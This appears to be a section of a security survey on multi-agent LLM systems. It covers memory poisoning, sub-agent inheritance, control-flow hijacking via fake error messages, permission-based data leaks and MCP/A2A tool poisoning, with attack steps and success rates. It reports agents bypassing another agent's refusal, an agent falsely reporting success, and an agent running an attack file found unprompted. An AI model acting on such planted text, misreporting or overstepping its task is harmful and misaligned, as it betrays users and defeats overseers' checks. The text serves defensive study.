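Dash and colleagues identify four ways content gets into an agent's memory. The agent may follow an instruction in outside text to remember something, or it may follow the developer's standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. The software may condense a long history into notes when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires text that looks like a command, so a filter that searches for commands can miss attacks through the others. In tests on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, the average attack success rate was 50.46%. The researchers counted an attack as successful once the attacker's message, or a paraphrase of it, was in memory.

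Summarising removes most of the signs that would identify the source. The model selects what seems important in its history and rewrites it in its own words. In a note about how to pay a supplier, it may leave out the sender's address, the small print and the date because they seem irrelevant. Dash and colleagues found that the prompts for this step typically don't include instructions to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, and that models cannot reliably identify a statement's source anyway. An attacker can also exploit the selection by repeating a claim in several documents, since the model may treat repetition as a sign of importance.

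Messages between agents, like saved memories, lose the record of where their information came from, but the original document is often still available during the same task. A memory may outlast the session that contained the document, so its source has to be recorded when it is saved. Software outside the model has to do this, because a source label written by the model can be as mistaken as the rest of its summary.

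Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed hostile text through each of these stages. They added it to one tool result in an agent's first task, then had the agent carry out further tasks, each in a new session with the same memory. The share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted is

P(acts) = P(retrieves) × P(acts | retrieves),

where "retrieves" means that the memory system returned at least part of the hostile content for that task. The table gives rounded results for 93 sequences of tasks with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The last column shows the effect of having another model tune the text to the particular memory system.

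| Memory system | Hostile text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on in all later tasks | Same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

Mem0 stores facts that a model extracts from each session, and the extraction may have discarded some attacks. Graphiti nearly always stored the hostile text, but its searches return relations between people and things, so the results often omitted that text. A company can therefore reduce the risk by choosing its memory system carefully, although an attacker who knows which system it uses can sometimes regain much of the attack's lost effectiveness.

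The amount of other material in memory also matters. In a harder test, the agent worked in several domains and its memory already contained about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then acted on the attack in at most 5.3% of later tasks with any memory system, and never with Letta. With Memora, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of the sequences. All of these tests used one agent over many sessions. A second agent sharing the memory could retrieve the same entry, but the experiment did not test whether that agent would act on it.

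### Images that leave false memories

An image can corrupt an assistant's memory without containing any instruction. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) made small pixel changes to pictures that users shared with an assistant, so that software would interpret each one as a different picture. They tuned the changes on public image encoders and had no access to the assistant's model or memory. Someone who sends a forged invoice already controls the scan, but this attacker needs a way to alter the user's picture before the assistant receives it, for example through a compromised image host.

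In one test, an attacker altered a picture that the user had also described in words. Averaged over five memory systems, 61.6% of the assistant's later answers resembled the attacker's picture. Correct answers fell by only about 17%, because the assistant could often find the answer in the saved conversation.

In the other test, the picture introduced a new topic, and the only description of it in memory was a caption a model had written from the altered version. The researchers report that the false claim appeared in 58.4% of later answers. The test may have used few questions, since each system's result is a multiple of one-sixteenth.

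The caption is a summary that was false from the start. Having a language model check captions before storage did not reduce the attack's success rate at all, because the captions were fluent and plausible and the model had nothing to compare them with. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, blurring the pictures first reduced the rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, although the researchers warn that stealthier attacks may still work on blurred pictures.

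### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article by a team member at the software security foundation OWASP, calls the attack MemoryTrap.

According to Cisco, the attack begins when a user asks Claude Code to set up someone else's repository. The agent offers to install the packages the code needs, the user agrees, and a script in one of the packages runs. The script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project and changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the context before each prompt. It also turns automatic memory back on if the user has disabled it. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as highly authoritative.

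The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and the agent complied each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key (a password for an online service). The agent recommended putting it directly in the project's source code and gave no warning. The effect persisted across projects, sessions and computer restarts. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco adds that a poisoned memory can spread to other users and sub-agents, but the original disclosure does not demonstrate this.

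Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gives a false memory less authority, but Cisco mentions no change to the global setting that the script also used. Anthropic also told Cisco that it regards the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, including any script that runs under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is a reasonable objection to treating MemoryTrap purely as a flaw in the agent, since a script with that much access could steal the key directly. But memory also gave the attacker a way to keep influencing the user's work through an assistant the user already trusted.

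David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that such attacks may still be mostly the work of researchers and that companies have time to prepare. Many published attacks also made assumptions that favoured the attacker. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier work for giving the attacker direct access to the memory store or to the agent.

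But some companies and criminals are already making such attempts. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons, that told a user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In May 2026, Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* reported on more than 34 malicious software packages that stole credentials and planted altered instruction files for coding agents. Neither count measures how often an agent later acted on the planted text.

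### What sub-agents inherit

An agent that creates a sub-agent has to give it some information to work with. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studies what happens when the parent is already compromised. The paper models a system as a tree, with a main agent at the root and exactly one parent for every other agent. Each new agent has a role, a set of permissions and a memory setting that determines whether it inherits all, a selected part or none of its parent's memory. It may exist for one task or indefinitely, and may hold a continuing conversation or only return a result.

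Let m(a) be the memory of parent a, m(b) that of its child b, and σ(a, b) the part that the parent selects. The first rule for a safe system is that the child's memory stays within its setting:

- m(b) ⊆ m(a) if the child should inherit everything
- m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) if it should inherit a part
- m(b) = ∅ if it should inherit nothing

Cai and colleagues also require that a child agent can use only the tools its role needs. Finally, they require that an agent can stop another only if it has permission to stop agents and is either that agent's direct parent or the main agent.

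If the software ignores the memory setting and copies everything, the child's memory m(b) is identical to the parent's memory m(a), including any hostile content. The child's own children inherit that content in the same way, so one injection into the main agent reaches every agent below it.

The researchers tested these rules on OpenClaw, with mostly default settings and command-line access switched on, and compared its design with those of Hermes and Agent Zero.

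| Problem | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Child receives memory it doesn't need | Demonstrated | Limited, because the child starts from a prompt written for its role |
| Child can use tools it doesn't need | Demonstrated | Present, but harder to exploit |
| Parent and child miss each other's updates | Demonstrated | Present |
| An agent can stop a sibling | Demonstrated | Doesn't arise, because the required kind of sub-agent is missing |

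In the memory test, researchers told OpenClaw's main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then created a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. This sub-agent also read out the file when it received a message containing "popcorn", though nobody had given it that instruction. In other tests, a sub-agent with an unrelated starting task ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login, and a sub-agent that reported the price of Bitcoin stopped a sibling sub-agent when told to.

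In the experiment on missed updates, the main agent checked a shared file and recorded that it was safe. A sub-agent changed the file, but the record stayed the same, which shows that a check can become outdated. Cai and colleagues also conclude that a child agent keeps hostile content after someone has cleaned its parent. This follows from the model, since editing the parent's content doesn't change the child's copy, but the experiment did not test it directly.

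OpenClaw showed the same main behaviours with models from five other vendors, which suggests that changing the model would not fix the problem. The study shows that these failures are possible, but it reports no success rates and so does not show how often they occur. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results of Hermes and Agent Zero largely to missing features, so future versions that add those features could have the same problems.

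### Recovery after a compromise

Suppose the company discovers the forged invoice after a month and deletes the scan. The note about account X is still in memory. Deleting the note as well may not be enough, because the voice agent may have repeated the number in a call summary, the orchestrator may have saved a payment procedure that uses it, and a sub-agent may hold a copy. Any of these could put the number back in the supplier notes.

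*MemoryDojo* measures this. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks for which a memory system returned hostile content, depending on the system, that content included at least one entry that the agent had created or rewritten after the original attack. With tuned text, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting the original entries would not have removed these newer ones. The shares may be higher in practice, because the benchmark left retrieved memories out of the record it saved after each task, and an agent that saves its full history would make more copies.

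Recovery therefore starts with tracing copies. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes MemLineage, a system that signs each memory entry, records which earlier entries it came from, and checks this record before sensitive actions. With such a record, the company could follow the account number from the scan to every note based on it, instead of having to search for the number and its paraphrases. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cautions that a rollback covers only the copies someone has found.

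The company also has to withdraw permissions that sub-agents have inherited. OpenClaw gives a new sub-agent its parent's login profiles as a fallback, so cleaning the sub-agent's memory would leave that access in place. The safest course is to stop the affected sub-agents and replace the credentials. For memory, Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of withdrawn items. A sub-agent could use a copied item only if the log showed no withdrawal of that item since the sub-agent copied it. They suggest that the software enforce this check because a model may not respond to it reliably.

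The next step is to restore the system's state. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists quarantining contaminated material, rolling back changes and repeating work from a safe checkpoint. The checkpoint must predate the first reading of the hostile scan, which may be weeks before anyone noticed a problem, and the repeated work must exclude the scan. The company would also need to reset the supplier's bank details to a number it had confirmed outside the system, though none of these steps would recover money already paid.

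A repair can fail by removing too little or too much. *memorywire* (2026) scores both in a test with 30 poisoned entries. If E is the success in removing poison, U the share of usefulness retained and R the resistance to the poison's return, each between 0 and 1, the score is

[2EU / (E + U)] × R.

Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the memory scores zero because U is zero. The best of seven procedures deleted entries from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. Filters that inspected the entries' content scored 0.036, because most looked for signs of injection or leaked secrets, while the poison consisted of plausible false statements. The best procedure used the source labels in memorywire's own storage format, and such labels help less if the entry was written by a trusted agent that had been deceived.

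Finally, the company has to check that the false memory no longer affects what the agents do, even if it finds no trace of the original entry. It could give them test invoices without account numbers and see which account they choose. If a surviving memory affects 21% of tasks, as with A-MEM, a single test misses it 79% of the time, and the company needs 13 independent tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If the memory affects 8% of tasks, the company needs 36.

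## Delegated authority and data passed between agents

A false account number in a message or in memory does no harm until an agent that can make payments acts on it. Most agents in a well-designed system can't make payments, so a fraudster needs one of them to request the payment from an agent that can.

### Borrowed permissions

A list of each agent's permissions shows only what it can do directly. Let P(i) be the set of actions that agent i can perform itself. Its reach R(i), the set of actions it can cause, also includes the reach of every agent that acts on its output:

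R(i) = P(i) ∪ R(j₁) ∪ R(j₂) ∪ …

where j₁, j₂ and so on are those agents. In the invoice system, the document agent can only report, but the orchestrator acts on its reports and the payments agent acts on the orchestrator's tasks. Bank transfers are therefore within the reach of all three. An auditor who looked only at direct permissions would rate the document agent as harmless.

Reach is a worst case, because any agent along the way could refuse. But agents usually check only whether the sender is allowed to make the request, and the orchestrator is allowed to assign any task. Yang and colleagues call it a transitive authorisation failure when instructions or delegated authority pass between agents and have effects outside their original purpose or scope. This can happen even when each handoff follows the rules.

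### The invoice, handoff by handoff

Suppose a clerk asks the system to pay this month's invoices, and one scanned invoice contains the false instruction to use account X. As described earlier, the instruction becomes a reported fact and then a task, and the payments agent changes the supplier's bank details.

Jing and colleagues divide an agent system along five boundaries. Four separate an agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its decisions, and other agents. The fifth separates the whole system from its environment. The fraud crosses three of these boundaries.

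| Handoff | Boundary | Why it passes | What disappears | Check that would stop the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan to document agent | System and environment | The company accepts invoices from anyone | Nothing yet | Software compares the account with the one on file and holds the invoice if they differ |
| Document agent to orchestrator | Agent and agent | Reporting changes is part of the document agent's job | Origin: a stranger's claim becomes a fact | Software labels the account as an unconfirmed claim and blocks tasks that rely on it |
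| Orchestrator to payments agent | Agent and agent | The orchestrator assigns all tasks | Purpose: a request to pay invoices becomes a request to edit a supplier's record | Software compares the task with the clerk's request, which did not include editing records |
| Payments agent to supplier record | Agent and execution | The payments agent may edit records | Scope: a claim on one invoice now governs every later payment | The record stays locked until an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file |

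Any of these checks would stop this fraud, but they differ in which other frauds they would stop. A check on scans would not stop a fraudster who phones the voice agent instead. The comparison with the clerk's request fails if the clerk asked the system to "deal with supplier correspondence", since that could include a change of account. The lock on the record covers every route, because all changes to bank details have to pass through it, but it makes honest suppliers wait for a phone call before their new details take effect.

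The lock also has to be part of the software. If it were only an instruction for the payments agent to confirm changes first, the agent might accept a message saying that the orchestrator had already confirmed the change. The earlier checks are still useful because the employee who makes the call needs to know that the new number came from a scan.

### Hijacking the flow of control

In the invoice fraud, the attacker's claim passes through the system as ordinary business information. An attacker can also imitate the messages that agents use to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content that agents produce from metadata, such as status reports and error messages, that the orchestrator uses to decide which agent to call next.

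Their attack starts when a user asks the system to open a file or web page that the attacker controls. It contains a fake error message, according to which the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The agent that reads files can't run programs, so it reports the error to the orchestrator, which looks for a workaround and tells the agent that executes code to run the file. The file-reading agent has then caused an action it had no permission to perform, by reporting what it read. The attack depends on the orchestrator's ability to recover from errors, which is largely why orchestrators are useful.

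The researchers tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. The malicious program would have given the attacker remote control of the computer, so the researchers altered the code-executing agent to record attempts to run it. When a web page led the system to download the attack file, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and orchestrator. The exact success rate is uncertain because the reported averages for AutoGen (58% to 64%) are lower than the simple means of the per-model rates listed beside them (about 67% to 77%). When the page was presented as a screenshot, with no machine-readable text, the attack still succeeded in 27% to 36% of trials on AutoGen.

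GPT-4o ran the malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials when the request arrived as an error report, but never when a user openly asked for it. Three older prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

Some systems completed the attack even after an agent had refused. In one run, the coding agent declined to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program. A safety judgement, like the origin of a claim, can be lost when one agent hands work to another. With no lure, one system described a harmless file, then explored the folder on its own, found an attack file and ran it.

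Triedman and colleagues treat control-flow hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection, but it fits the usual definition of indirect injection. The older templates may have performed poorly partly because their wording was never meant for orchestrators. The researchers didn't compare these teams with a single agent that had the same tools, so their results show that dividing work among agents gave little protection, but not that the division created the weakness. The models date from 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the loss of refusals has more to do with how the agents reported to each other than with any one model.

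Later work on control-flow hijacking produced a harder test, CFH-Hard. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, outside content enters the system, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches an agent allowed to write code or send email. If the orchestrator revises its plan along the way, the attacker's influence can also persist in the saved plan. Each step may look valid on its own, so a monitor has to track both content and authority throughout the run.

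### Access control that follows the user

The obvious remedy is to give an agent only the permissions of its current user. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested a system with that restriction, in which an orchestrator directed one agent that queried a staff database and another that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. If the user lacked access to the private table, the database agent could not read it or even find out that it existed, so no request from an unprivileged attacker could obtain the numbers.

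The attacker instead writes instructions into a text field of the public table. Someone with full access later asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the planted text while it has that person's access and retrieves the private numbers. It then tells the orchestrator to have them sent to an outside address, and the email agent sends them.

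The access check passes because the logged-in user is entitled to the data. The check doesn't take into account whose text the agent has just read. Under Willison and Bista's rule, the agent's privileges would have dropped as soon as it read a field that less privileged people could write to.

The researchers tried ten attacks, each in two versions, one written with knowledge of the database's structure and one without. They tested every version with each of five harmless questions and three database sizes, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. The table gives the average number of user queries per successful attack, as a range over the three database sizes.

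| Model | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

Keeping the structure secret helped only modestly. Even o4-mini's low rate could matter. If 100 privileged employees at a company each made one query a day that retrieved the planted text, a success rate of 1 in 500 would produce a leak about every five days.

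Naik and colleagues also tested the database agent both alone and under an orchestrator, a comparison missing from the control-flow experiments. For this test, they removed the email agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying private data into the public table. With attacks that used no knowledge of the database, attacks on GPT-4.1 took 167 to 250 queries per success when the agent ran alone and 42 to 63 with an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack alone but failed once in 78 to 500 queries with an orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly more resistant with an orchestrator, where attacks took 24 to 62 queries per success, compared with 23 to 39 alone. Adding an orchestrator therefore made attacks succeed more often against some models and less often against others, and testing the database agent alone would not have predicted which.

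In another test, they used Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini for the other agents. Attacks succeeded once every 6 to 16 queries because GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the malicious instruction in a way that hid its intent from Claude, the more resistant model. When they swapped the models, attacks succeeded in only two of six conditions, once every 84 queries in one and once every 250 in the other. A company that can afford only one highly resistant model should therefore probably use it for the agents that read outside text, even though the orchestrator seems more important.

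### Separating judgement from permission

Many designs add an agent that reviews each action before another agent carries it out. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the reviewer fails. They used LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, to build a pipeline with four roles. The Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order, the Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, the Validator approves or rejects the task, and the Executor makes changes to a store of 1,000 email records. In each of three runs, the pipeline received 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

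The researchers tested two attacks. In one, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals without consulting a model. In the other, agent hijacking, a retrieved document falsely claimed that the task already had approval and gave a confidence score for it.

They measured the outcome at two points. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carries out. The Judgment Bypass Rate is

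JBR = N_b / N_a,

where N_a is the number of unsafe tasks under attack and N_b the number in which the attack skipped or defeated the Validator's review. A high JBR with a low Unsafe Action Rate means that the reviewer failed but something after it prevented the harm.

The Executor's authorisation check had two parts. The Executor required a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and it consulted a separate policy that listed which actions were allowed on which data.

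| Attack | Authorisation check | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking, with Observer | On | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

The 100% bypass rate follows from the design, since the forged approvals never involved a review. The more informative result comes from the ablation, which tested the token and the policy separately against an attacker who had the secret key for signing tokens. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none. A signature shows that someone with the key approved a task, so whoever steals the key can approve anything. The ablation used a single run of the 60 tasks and did not test an attacker without the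 key, against whom the token should be more useful.

The policy let no unsafe action through, but its original version copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so the result could only show that the software enforced the policy. The researchers then wrote a second policy without access to the labels, and it also let no unsafe action through. However, they had written the tasks themselves, and their second policy agreed with all 60 labels, whereas a real company's policy would have gaps.

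Agent hijacking never led to an unsafe action, even with the authorisation check off. The Validator treated the false approval as so suspicious that it rejected around half of the safe tasks too. The check can't account for the fall from 59.3% to 49.1%, because it can only block tasks and never rescue them. Safin and colleagues attribute the fall to variation in the model's judgement.

To reduce these false alarms, the experimenters added an Observer, another call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval from the Researcher's summary before the Validator reads it. The number of safe tasks blocked fell from 53 to 8 out of 108 (49.1% to 7.4%). With the suspicious claim gone, however, the Validator approved about 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks, and the policy stopped them. These few cases are arguably the best evidence for the policy, because a working model made the mistakes, rather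 than the experimenters simulating them. The Observer's success rate is less likely to carry over to other attacks, because its instructions described the kind of claim that this attack used.

### Who is asking, and on whose behalf

A system can apply different rules to different agents only if it can tell them apart. Companies often give software a service account, a login for a program rather than a person. If all four agents in the invoice system share one, the bank cannot refuse the document agent anything it allows the payments agent. The log also records every action under the same name, and an administrator who suspects one agent cannot withdraw its access without stopping the others.

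Self-declared roles cause a similar problem. An agent's claim to be the compliance checker is only text, which an attacker's content can also produce. The receiver's software has to establish the role from something the sender can't simply write, such as a credential the company issued to that agent.

Verified identities alone would not have stopped the invoice fraud, because the payments agent also needs information about whom the orchestrator is acting for and what that person wanted. A delegation token can carry this information. When the clerk starts the job, software outside the models creates the token, a signed record of the clerk's identity, the purpose (paying approved invoices for March), the limits (at most $5,000 each, only to accounts on file) and an expiry time. The token stays with the job through every handoff.

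An agent that passes the job on may narrow the limits but not widen them. If S₀ is the set of actions the clerk authorised and S_k the set that remains after k handoffs, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ … ⊇ S_n,

and the payments agent may perform an action only if it belongs to both S_n and P(payments agent). A change of bank details isn't in S₀, so the software rejects it no matter how convincingly the orchestrator words the task. The token in effect cuts each agent's reach down to what the clerk wanted done.

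A similar token would have helped against OMNI-LEAK. The privileged user's login gave access to the private table, but a token limited to finding a colleague's department would not have permitted reading social security numbers or emailing them to a stranger.

Yang and colleagues list Agentic JWT, a proposal named after a common format for signed tokens, among the early designs of this kind. It binds authorisation to the user's intent. They consider two problems unsolved: how to preserve intent, scope and provenance when agents rewrite messages, and how a company can revoke authority that has already spread to other agents. Short expiry times limit the damage in the second case but don't undo actions already taken.

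The first problem is harder because ordinary code can check an amount or an account number, but not whether a free-text task fits a purpose such as dealing with supplier correspondence. Checking that requires judgement, probably from another model. Safin and colleagues cite Ando's earlier work on the "Alignment Paradox", in which an independent auditor approves an unsafe action because it matches the user's request. A token also can't show whether the facts behind a permitted action are true. If the clerk authorises the system to update suppliers' details, account X is within the token's limits.

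### What agents reveal to each other

Delegation passes on data as well as authority. An agent that hands over a task often includes everything it knows about the task, and the final answer may not show this. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured the difference between what agents share and what the final answer reveals, using 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario typically has 29 sensitive fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers, of which the task needs about three. Two experts in the relevant area judged which fields were necessary. The researchers counted a leak if any other sensitive field appeared in a channel.

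Each scenario ran on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

| Channel | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Single agent's final answer | 43.2% |
| Team's final answer | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the team's three channels | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of El Yagoubi and colleagues' runs, data leaked into a message or the memory but not into the final answer. This is a share of all runs, although they describe it as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss. Such a check would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere.

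These leaks can happen without an attacker. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with the strongest type of attacker. A separate test of four frameworks without attacks found lower rates, between 28% and 35%. The researchers' own breakdown contradicts their explanation that the gap comes from the attacks included in the main figure.

Most of these leaks also never reached an outsider. They violate data minimisation, the principle that each part of a system should receive only the data its task requires, which privacy law often demands. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish such violations from breaches of confidentiality. The comparison with a single agent is also somewhat uneven, because a single agent has no internal messages in which data could leak. The extra copies are dangerous in practice because they end up in logs, in memory and in agents that an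 attacker may later compromise. If the document agent in the invoice system receives every supplier's bank details with each task, an attacker can request them through an instruction hidden in a scan.

Checks on final answers do not reduce internal leaks. In a smaller test, a filter reduced leaks in the answer from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. A privacy instruction to the models reduced leaks in the answer to 19%, but internal leaks only to 29%. The researchers then built a prototype that masked unnecessary fields in messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the masked data.

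Such a mask has to detect more than fixed formats. In a breakdown of 226 leaks, 184 were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. The leak rates come from teams of only two agents, using models released in 2024. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large.

### Permitted disclosures that combine

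Even perfect minimisation of each message can fail, because several permitted disclosures may together reveal something the rules forbid. Suppose the company keeps the unit prices it pays confidential. The document agent may tell warehouse staff how many units arrived, and the voice agent may confirm the total of a payment to a caller who quotes the invoice number. Someone who learns that the company received 400 units and paid $9,200 can work out that each one cost $23. Neither agent has mentioned a unit price, so a filter on either agent's messages would find nothing to remove.

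The same can happen inside the system if one agent receives both numbers, calculates the price and passes it on as its own conclusion. To prevent this, the software would have to mark the result as derived from both sources and apply the restriction on prices to it. For outside recipients, the company could record what each person has learned from all of its agents, but two people could get around this by pooling their answers. A simpler option is to reveal less, for example by having the voice agent confirm only that a payment has gone out.

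Yang and colleagues found little research on how restrictions on data survive summarising, copying and joint inference. They also point out that the system's design is itself worth protecting. In studies they review, researchers extracted the agents' prompts, tools and architecture, and inferred which agents communicate with each other. A fraudster who learned that the payments agent acts on any task from the orchestrator would know they only had to deceive the orchestrator.

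## Tools, connectors and agent marketplaces

So far, the invoice system has consisted of agents the company set up itself. A real system would also use components from others, such as a connector to the accounting software or a translation agent run by another firm. The company's agents use each component's ordinary-language description to decide what to do, so whoever writes that description can influence them before any invoice arrives.

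### An MCP connection, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard that lets agents discover and call external tools. A server offers the tools, and a client in the software around the model connects to the server. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets out its rules for tools.

Suppose the company connects its payments agent to a server that converts currencies.

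1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines which inputs the tool accepts.
2. The client puts these definitions into the model's context.
3. The model outputs a request for a tool, with an amount and two currencies, and the client sends it to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns text, images, sound, links or structured data, which the client adds to the agent's history.

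A tool server supplies text to the model both before a call, in the tool's description, and after it, in the result. A hostile result works like any other indirect prompt injection. A hostile description has a wider reach because it can enter the context of every task, including those that never use the tool.

The protocol lets the model choose and call tools automatically. It recommends but doesn't require that a person be able to refuse a call and that the client show the user what data it is about to send.

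A server can also annotate a tool, for example as read-only. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this as a compromise in which every annotation is a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it. If a client skips confirmation for tools marked read-only, a dishonest server can avoid confirmation by marking its tools read-only.

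The July version removed protocol-level sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a batch of payments, now returns an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. The server should check the caller's permission on every call, because knowing a handle doesn't prove that the caller is allowed to use it. Without that check, an attacker who got another customer's handle into the agent's context could make the agent change that customer's batch. If a server doesn't authenticate callers, anyone with the handle can use it, and handles can end up in logs, memories and messages to other agents.

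Akamai, which sells security products, says the new version of MCP eliminates protocol-level session hijacking and unsolicited server prompts, but warns that developers must now build important security boundaries themselves. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the same shift and says companies have 12 months to prepare, so older versions will probably remain in use until mid-2027.

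### How A2A agents find each other

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 as a standard for how agents discover one another and exchange tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, A2A has four basic objects: an Agent Card describes an agent and how to reach it, a task is a unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is what the task produces.

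If the orchestrator needs an invoice translated, its software can fetch a translation agent's card, often from a standard location on the provider's website. The software puts the card's text into the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator decides whether to send the task. The translation agent may ask for more information before it returns the translated invoice as an artifact.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools, which it calls opaque execution. This protects the provider's trade secrets, but leaves the orchestrator with little information about an agent except its Agent Card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that the card can influence the choice of agent before the advertised agent has done anything.

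### What the protocols check

| Question | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | Authentication is optional, but servers must control access to their tools | The server applies the authentication methods that its card declares, if any |
| Who wrote the description? | Tool definitions have no signature field | The publisher may sign the card |
| Is the description true? | Left to the client | Left to the client |
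| Can it change later? | Yes, and a server that supports notifications should announce the change | Yes, and the publisher can sign the new card |
| Does a person approve the action? | Recommended | Left to the client |

An A2A server can comply with the protocol's authentication rules without identifying its callers. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial guide, quotes a requirement that servers authenticate every request using the methods declared in their cards, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that declaring a method is optional.

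Signed cards have a similar weakness. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the publisher converts the card to a standard form and signs it, and the client verifies the signature with a key from an address that the signature can specify. A fraudster can therefore sign a card and direct clients to the fraudster's own key. To detect this, the client needs its own list of accepted signers. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* makes the operator responsible for that list and for deciding what happens when a signer revokes a key or card. As with signed messages between agents, the claims in a properly signed card may still be false.

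### Descriptions that act as instructions

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes a newer supply-chain risk, in which a compromised component changes an agent's behaviour through plain language, without altering any program files. A malicious-code scanner would miss this change. Searching the text for instructions isn't a reliable test either, because honest descriptions also tell the agent when and how to use a tool.

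In tool poisoning, the attacker puts hostile instructions in a tool's description. The currency server's description might include an instruction to send the supplier's bank details with every conversion request. The payments agent would then send those details to the server in an ordinary call, so the attacker wouldn't have to break into anything.

*MCPTox*, a benchmark from August 2025, tested attacks that use poisoned tool descriptions, with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Its 1,312 cases covered ten kinds of harm. The poisoned tool didn't have to run, because its description could lead the agent to misuse a legitimate tool. Of the 20 models tested, o1-mini followed the attacker in 72.8% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which the researchers attributed to their better instruction-following. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.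 An attack can also fail without a refusal, if the agent ignores the instruction or carries it out wrongly. These models are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

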